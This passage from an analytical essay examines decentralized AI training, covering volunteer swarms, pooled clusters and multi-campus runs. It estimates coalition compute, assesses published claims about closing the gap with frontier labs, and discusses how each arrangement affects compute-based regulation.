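That is a third of Grok 4's compute and almost eight times GPT-4's. It is also close to Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025. The frontier had probably moved well beyond this by 2026. If frontier compute grew 5x a year, the coalition would have been behind by a factor of about 14 in mid-2026.

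The result depends most on how well the chips are used and how long the partners continue. Pooled runs have usually reported efficiency as a share of the chips' 16-bit peak, and on that measure INTELLECT-1 reached about 40% and Covenant-72B about 24%. The assumed 30% at 8 bits equals 60% at 16 bits, which is more than either run achieved.

| Assumption | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 30% of the 8-bit peak for 100 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
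| 40% of the 16-bit peak, as in INTELLECT-1 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 24% of the 16-bit peak, as in Covenant-72B | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 30% of the 8-bit peak for nine months | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |

Even the lowest figure is more than 100 times Covenant-72B's compute. Changing the replica penalty within a reasonable range matters less. With no penalty, the first result would rise to 2.6 × 10²⁶.

The partners' connections would need to be fast, though not as fast as a large company's private fibre. If the coalition trained a model with a trillion parameters in batches of 63 million tokens (the batch size DeepSeek v3 used), each partner would take about 13 seconds per step and a little over six minutes for 30 steps. With Covenant-72B's compression, the updates from the other nine partners would come to about 2 terabits. Downloading them would take 20 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, more than three minutes at 10 Gbit/s, and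 33 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, which is over five times as long as the computing.

This assumes that compression that worked for 72 billion parameters would also work for a trillion, and nobody has published a test of that. Each partner's 5,000 H100s have about 400 terabytes of memory, more than enough for the 16-terabyte training state.

The main problem for a volunteer swarm doing the same work would be finding enough people. Pluralis-8B's roughly 100 machines, including Pluralis' own, delivered 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Reaching the coalition's 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would take about 350,000 such machines running for 100 days. Folding@home had more devices than that, but a run with Pluralis-8B's requirements attracted 612 applicants.

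The coalition needs only ten partners, and its 50,000 chips amount to 0.3% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The difficulty is paying for the run and agreeing on its terms. The run would use 120 million GPU-hours, which would cost $240 million, or $24 million per partner, at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Partners who own their chips would instead give up 100 days of other work on them. The partners would also have to agree on what to train, who may use the result, and what happens if someone leaves halfway.

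A group with $240 million in cash could rent 50,000 GPUs from one provider and avoid the replica penalty. The coalition makes more sense for institutions that already own clusters, such as national computing centres, or for partners who don't want to depend on a single provider.

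## Claims that carry evidence from one arrangement to another

Investors in decentralized AI cite the growth rate of 20x a year as a reason to expect decentralized training to overtake the largest companies, but that rate combines swarms with pooled servers. Other writers cite slow home connections, or the small size of the runs so far, to dismiss arrangements that nobody has tried.

### Growth rates and the closing gap

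In Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), Jake Brukhman describes decentralized training as a third competitor in the AI race between the United States and China. "The question is no longer whether the gap will close, but when," he writes. Brukhman runs CoinFund, an investment firm with stakes in decentralized AI companies.

Brukhman's evidence is Epoch AI's finding that training over the internet had been growing 20x a year and frontier training 5x. He leaves out Epoch AI's conclusion from the same numbers that internet runs would not catch up this decade. Epoch AI doubted that the projects could recruit enough hardware.

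He also treats Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B as examples of the same thing, and writes that Pluralis trained its model across "thousands" of GPUs. The run had about 100 machines at a time, and 330 outside nodes took part over its whole length. Taken separately, swarms have grown roughly 2.4x a year, so their gap with the frontier has about doubled each year. Pooled clusters grew 5x to 10x a year, judging by only two runs, so they either kept pace with the frontier or gained on it slowly.

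Brukhman then applies the running costs of home devices to all decentralized training, saying that people have already paid for these devices and do not need to cool them. Covenant-72B's servers did need cooling, and peers that rented them paid by the hour. His argument combines the large model trained on pooled clusters with the low costs of a volunteer swarm, but no run has had both.

His better argument does not depend on the gap closing. He expects demand for models that specialise in fields such as biology and materials science. These models take expertise, data and only a moderate amount of compute. Covenant-72B used somewhat more compute than GPT-3, so pools can already train models of a useful size. He also recalls that critics called decentralized training impossible, then too expensive, then too small, and that new runs kept proving them wrong. That is fair as a reply to the objection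 that it could not work at all, but Covenant-72B was still a thousand times smaller than Grok 4.

Brukhman compares this to personal computers displacing IBM's mainframes. But personal computers succeeded by doing separate jobs for separate owners, and nobody had to link millions of them to do one mainframe's job. The analogy fits his specialised models much better than it fits a swarm that trains one giant model.

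His claim would be defensible if he limited it to pooled servers and said that they have at least kept pace with frontier compute since 2024.

### Commodity links and commodity hardware

When Covenant AI left the Bittensor network in April 2026, the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained wrote that more than 70 contributors had trained Covenant-72B "on commodity hardware". Lidin and colleagues instead describe "commodity internet links" between peers. They expected every peer to have at least eight B200 GPUs, the same minimum given in Covenant AI's model card, and some had more. Unchained's wording could easily lead readers to think the contributors used gaming computers.

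Unchained may have used the phrase as engineers often do, to mean standard products rather than custom-built machines. B200s qualify, but so do the 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3, so the phrase would not distinguish Covenant-72B from an ordinary datacenter run. Covenant-72B was unusual in its open admission. Lidin and colleagues call this "fully democratized" participation, which could be misread in a similar way, because removing the whitelist did not make the server cheaper. More accurately, anyone with eight B200s could join over an ordinary internet connection without asking permission.

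A claim from 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, does the same with bandwidth. Two weeks after Covenant AI announced its model, 0G Labs said in a press release that it had trained a larger one, with 107 billion parameters, eight months earlier "on standard consumer bandwidth". It had developed the technology with China Mobile, the world's largest mobile network operator. The links ran at 1 Gbps. Some households can buy a connection that fast, so the phrase is not plainly false. But 1 Gbps is about 17 times the 60 Mbps that Epoch AI gives as a typical home upload speed, and is closer to what a datacenter server has.

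Memory as well as bandwidth would have kept home computers out. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 107-billion-parameter model takes about 1.7 terabytes, which is more than a server with eight B200s can hold in GPU memory and about 70 times the memory of a 24 GB gaming card. 0G Labs lists pipeline parallelism as one of its methods, so each machine would have held only part of the model. Even so, training at a consumer's connection speed does not show that a consumer's machine could have taken part.

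0G Labs called its model the largest decentralized one on record because it had 48% more parameters than Covenant-72B. Training compute also depends on the number of tokens, so parameter counts alone are not enough to tell which run was larger. The company said in March 2026 that it was training the model again in public and would release the weights, checkpoints and test results, which would let outsiders check the claim. Until then, the claim is best read as the company's own report that it trained a large model over server-grade links.

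### Protein folding and mining as precedents for training

Gensyn named its essay *GPT@home* after Folding@home, and argues for training on "all of the world's compute", including laptops and eventually phones. Gensyn does not claim that unpaid volunteers could do this. It concedes that Folding@home fell well short of the cluster that trained GPT-4, and turns to cryptocurrency networks, which pay their participants.

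Folding@home's 2 million devices are weaker evidence for AI training on phones and laptops than they appear. Kryś and colleagues count 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors at the project's peak, and calculate that the GPUs did about 94% of the arithmetic, or roughly 8 trillion operations per second each. They also warn against converting the total into training compute, because the workloads are so different.

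Ethereum mining is Gensyn's best precedent, though its essay gives it only one sentence. At its peak, Ethereum used about 70 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, spread over what Gensyn says were several million GPUs, not the specialised chips that Bitcoin miners use. At 300 watts per card, that electricity would power some 27 million cards, so either the electricity figure or the GPU count is probably wrong, but both imply many times more GPUs than Folding@home had. This is decent evidence that regular payment can bring in millions of GPUs.

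The evidence is still about machines that work alone, as Bitcoin's do. A card with 8 GB of memory was enough, a third of what Pluralis required. Gensyn acknowledges the problem in general terms, writing that "not all compute is fungible".

Gensyn's comparison with Bitcoin is also out of date. The essay puts Bitcoin's electricity use at 150 terawatt-hours a year, a hundred times as much as the largest AI cluster then planned, with 100,000 H100s. By September 2026 the largest operating AI site drew about 946 MW, or 8.3 terawatt-hours a year, so Bitcoin's lead over a single site had shrunk to about 18-fold. Gensyn predicted that paid networks would keep exceeding AI datacenters "multiple times over". That is still true of electricity, but the margin is falling quickly, and none of Bitcoin's machines can train a model.

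So paid networks have assembled more power than any AI developer, and one of them did it with ordinary GPUs. The training runs so far are too small to show whether the same owners would accept the memory requirements, constant connection and long periods of participation that training needs.

### Frontier models from consumer devices

In 2024, two years before Pluralis-8B, Alexander Long of Pluralis defined decentralized training as training on "heterogeneous swarms of consumer-grade compute". He argued that it might produce the best models of all, because a swarm could assemble far more compute than any company. He also answered four objections, each in what he considered its strongest form.

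The bandwidth objection is that training over links hundreds of times slower than a datacenter's would take far too long. Long replied that researchers had already trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200 Mb/s connections with only about a twofold slowdown, no worse than using chips one generation old. He also listed ideas for reducing traffic further, such as letting machines apply updates calculated from slightly outdated parameters.

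This answer has held up fairly well. Pluralis-8B was more than six times as large, and it processed about 63% as many tokens per unit of peak computing power as a centralized run, a 1.6x slowdown. That figure doesn't include any loss of quality from the compressed design.

Long rejected the objection that a large model's layers would not fit on small devices, saying that most of them do, and Pluralis-8B supports this for cards with 24 GB. His comparison of laptops with datacenter chips is less convincing. He describes the memory of some consumer machines as only marginally slower, but by his own figures an M3 Max moves 400 gigabytes per second and an H100 moves 3,300. The two are close only per watt, since the laptop chip uses about 100 watts and the H100 about 700. Matching the memory speed of one H100 would therefore take about eight laptops, which would have to pass the model's activations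 between them.

The third objection is about cost. Long pointed out that datacenters spend about 40% of their operating budget on cooling, which scattered machines don't need, and that small sites could use cheap power from sources such as landfill gas. He added that idle time matters less when the owner is using the machine for something else anyway. This is true for the owner, but a swarm whose GPUs are busy half the time needs twice as many, which makes recruitment harder.

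Long, however, expected the best model to win most of the market, so a swarm that could train a better model could be less efficient and still compete. His case therefore rests not on cost but on his answer to the fourth objection, that a swarm can never get big enough. He granted that Folding@home's peak was about two orders of magnitude below the computing power Meta planned to buy in 2024 alone, but cited Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts as evidence that a swarm could get bigger.

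Most of those 17 gigawatts belong to industrial operators with specialised chips, so they are weak evidence of how many people would lend a gaming card. Long proposed that small swarms start by adapting existing models for narrow uses, such as copying a voice or editing images, and grow gradually. That is a sensible answer to the complaint that a swarm produces nothing of value until it is enormous. But Pluralis-8B had only about 60 outside machines at a time, and they supplied less than half of its compute. The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than Long's, that consumer and workstation cards can do much of the computation in training an 8-billion-parameter model when one operator runs the critical parts.

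### The slow internet and every distant site

The best-known dismissal is Ege Erdil's objection to training on ordinary computers, which Transformer summarized in one sentence: "The internet is too slow and unreliable to manage frontier training runs." In the article, that sentence is about ordinary computers, and the next topic is small datacenters, which Transformer says might be able to train together. Quoted alone, the sentence also rules out pooled servers, and a reader who knows only the phrase "decentralized training" could apply it to company campuses as well.

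Company campuses do not use the public internet to merge a model across sites. In Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design, the sites merge a model of 72 trillion parameters over private fibre in about 0.2 seconds, so Erdil's argument does not apply to them.

Pooled servers are the difficult case, because they do rely on the internet. Epoch AI, where Erdil worked at the time, later concluded that training over the internet at frontier scale was "likely feasible". Both judgments could be right, because Erdil was talking about ordinary computers, while Epoch AI started from INTELLECT-1, whose servers had eight H100s each.

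Epoch AI estimates that lower-precision numbers and sparser updates would let INTELLECT-1's links support a model eight times as large. Compute grows with the square of model size, because developers train larger models on more text, so the run could use 64 times as much compute. Sending updates while the servers keep working would double the model size again, quadrupling compute. By this estimate, the run could use 256 times the compute of INTELLECT-1, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

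This is roughly the scale of GPT-4 and about a thirtieth that of Grok 4. The estimate is optimistic, because the eightfold saving is nearer fourfold once the positions of the values are counted. That lowers the total to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To reach the frontier, a pool would need more compression or faster links, and Epoch AI says that developers have not tested many of the techniques at scale or in combination. Covenant-72B has since shown that much stronger compression works at 72 billion parameters.

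Erdil's objection therefore still looks right for home computers that would have to pass activations along a chain at 60 Mbps. For pooled servers, better compression and faster connections keep raising the limit set by link speed, and no run has come close enough to the frontier to show where that limit is.

### The thousandfold gap and coalitions that have not trained anything

Epoch AI's main forecast is that "it's unlikely that decentralized developers will amass frontier amounts of compute this decade". Epoch bases this on the 1,000-fold gap between Grok 4 and the largest internet runs, and on the limits suggested by Folding@home and Bitcoin. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar comparison in his newsletter (*ImportAI 449*). He estimates that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, while companies train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands, and calls the run "a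 long way from the frontier".

Clark's estimate is about right for the chips in each merge. He cautiously concludes from it that distributed training could shift power from single companies to "a larger federated collective", but only if it catches up. He can also imagine people running models trained this way on their own devices while companies run their proprietary models in the cloud.

Both comparisons describe start-ups that recruited participants one server at a time. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent of these start-ups had raised about $145 million between them, well short of the $240 million that a single run by ten partners with 5,000 H100s each might cost. The gap so far therefore depends partly on what these companies could afford, and it is weak evidence about a group of national computing centres that already own their machines.

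Epoch AI, however, expects the companies with the most money to avoid training over the internet because they can build more efficient datacenters, which would leave the method to smaller companies. Kryś and colleagues add that a large company can quickly adopt any improvement that small developers find. A coalition could therefore narrow the gap without overtaking anyone.

But this reply assumes that partners choose between pooling and building. A public computing centre usually cannot sell its cluster to buy a share of a larger one, so it has to choose between pooling and training something smaller alone. Kryś and colleagues ask for a precise estimate of how much compute small and medium-sized clusters could pool. The calculation for ten partners gave about half of Grok 4's compute, or a third after the replica penalty, but it is only a worked example, because nobody has established how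 many such partners exist or would take part. Stated fairly, the forecast would cover only networks that start-ups assemble from individual servers or home machines.

### Large campuses as a reason not to pool

Developers keep building larger single sites, which some writers see as evidence against spreading training out. Transformer concedes that it is hard to say how much distance reduces efficiency, but infers from the "push for giant data centers" that the loss must be substantial, since companies still want such sites despite the difficulty of finding enough power in one place.

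The inference has some force, because companies would have had little reason to put up with long waits for grid connections and build their own power plants if splitting a run had no drawbacks. However, they may simply want to avoid the extra work and points of failure. A commenter on the LessWrong post *scaling of ai training runs will slow down after gpt 5* argued that staying in one datacenter is easier and companies had not yet needed more, so their choice is "hardly evidence that it's very hard to implement". The commenter thought that a project costing more than a billion dollars could probably get distributed training working on schedule, and cited Google's report that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several datacenters.

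Transformer itself reports contrary evidence from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who said that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its datacenters. That is about 25 times what Epoch AI budgeted for the fibre and switches of a ten-gigawatt training run, though the contracts probably serve Microsoft's whole cloud business. Microsoft would have less reason to spend so much on these links if it thought training across distant sites had no future.

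The growth of campuses is even weaker evidence about pooled clusters. A university with 2,000 GPUs cannot respond to a power shortage by building a gigawatt site. When a company opens a larger campus, the university falls further behind the frontier, but its reasons for sharing a run with others stay the same. The evidence supports only the conclusion that companies able to build one very large site have so far preferred to do so first.

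### What each arrangement means for regulators

Many proposals for regulating advanced AI rely on tracking the hardware. They work best when few parties own enough chips and the sites are easy to find. The table compares the arrangements as of 2026, using the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a model counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise.

| | Volunteer swarm | Pooled clusters | Multi-campus run |
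|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable parties | One operator, plus up to a few hundred machine owners | One organiser, plus dozens of server operators | One developer |
| Visibility of the sites | Machines in homes and rented servers, with nothing to see from outside | Servers inside datacenters that also do other work | Very large buildings with their own power supply and fibre |
| Who could report | The operator, and companies that rent out machines | The organiser, cloud providers and chip sellers | The developer, chip sellers, utilities and fibre companies |
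| Largest documented run against the EU threshold | About 300 times below | About 20 times below | About 5 times above, if Gemini 1.0 Ultra's datacenters were far enough apart to count |

Multi-campus runs change little for a regulator. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own datacenters that could supply a frontier run, even across several locations. A government could follow those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went. Transformer says that linking the sites also takes fibre construction that would be easy to notice. Construction is a less certain sign than chip purchases, since Microsoft built its network partly from older lines, but the companies that sold or leased those lines would know the customer. Epoch AI agrees that large sites joined by dedicated fibre are easy to track.

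This reassurance does not automatically extend to pooled clusters. Heim and Pilz's dozen are companies that could do a frontier run alone, whereas a coalition would be made up of organisations that could not. Surely many more than a dozen organisations own 5,000 GPUs. But the coalition's members would be institutions with names, budgets and contracts with each other, so a regulator would have more parties to ask but little difficulty identifying them. Their run would also use about 26 times the EU's compute threshold, so every partner would know that the rules applied.

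Pooled runs so far fall below such thresholds for the simpler reason that they are small. Epoch AI notes that rules enforced through large datacenters cannot cover models that developers can train without them. As internet runs grow, the smallest model that such rules can reliably cover grows too. At the scale of Covenant-72B, that model would have capabilities that leading companies had reached by 2023.

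Open admission makes accountability harder to assign, though not impossible. Covenant AI chose the model, the data and the hardware requirement, and published the result under its own name. Bittensor, the underlying blockchain, may also have had few decision-makers. According to Unchained, a website citing whistleblowers claimed that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure controlled by its co-founder Jacob Steeves. The claim is unproven, and Steeves' public response did not address it.

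Brukhman presents the apparent difficulty of controlling swarms as an advantage, writing that a data center "can be outspent, sanctioned, or seized" and that a network of millions of devices cannot. No network of that size has trained a model. If a court had ordered Pluralis to switch off its 44 machines, training of Pluralis-8B would have stopped at once, because only Pluralis ran the first and last stages.

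Kryś and colleagues worry about what happens if developers remove this dependence. In a true peer-to-peer network, which no developer had yet achieved when they wrote, the machines would coordinate among themselves and nobody could stop the run. They have the same concern about running a finished model. Today, serving an open model that anyone can download to many users still takes specialised hardware, mostly in large clusters where a government could intervene. A swarm that both trained and ran its own model would leave governments without that option too.

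*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on verifying AI rules and treaties, goes further and suggests that the ability to detect frontier training runs "could erode within a decade". It bases this on Kryś and colleagues' observation that start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. INTELLECT-1, the best-documented of these, shows that a small run can be hard to notice from outside, but that was already true of any run on 14 servers in one room. The paper does repeat Kryś and colleagues' caveat that nobody knows whether these methods can keep up with the frontier.

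The paper also cites Mueller, a more radical sceptic, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require control over all computing infrastructure. This may be true for a rule meant to reach every home computer, but it is a poor description of a rule about runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, which only a few companies can currently carry out.

One owner might also spread its hardware over many small sites, which would leave a single accountable party but make that party harder to identify.

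Kryś and colleagues do not think this makes hardware less important, because low-communication methods let a run's chips be spread out but don't reduce how many it needs. They expect export controls to stay relevant, and suggest that governments look at the networking inside servers and the speed of GPU memory. Controls on these would suit pooled clusters, since every participant in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B needed a server with eight closely connected GPUs, but would hardly affect a swarm whose members bring one GPU each. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized training is good or bad overall, but say governments may not need to intervene if it stays far enough behind the frontier and defences improve.

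Reinforcement learning could weaken several of these distinctions. Transformer warns that it needs much less communication between chips, so companies could spread the work without the large facilities or big fibre projects that make their runs easy to monitor now. INTELLECT-2 showed that more than 800 nodes could generate the attempts for such a run, but it is less clear that the run improved the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, and they could not tell whether distributing the run or some other flaw was the cause. Erdil was also cautious about reinforcement learning, which he said researchers still understood less well. In INTELLECT-2, a small group of nodes still updated the model, and Prime Intellect ran the project, so a regulator would have known whom to contact.
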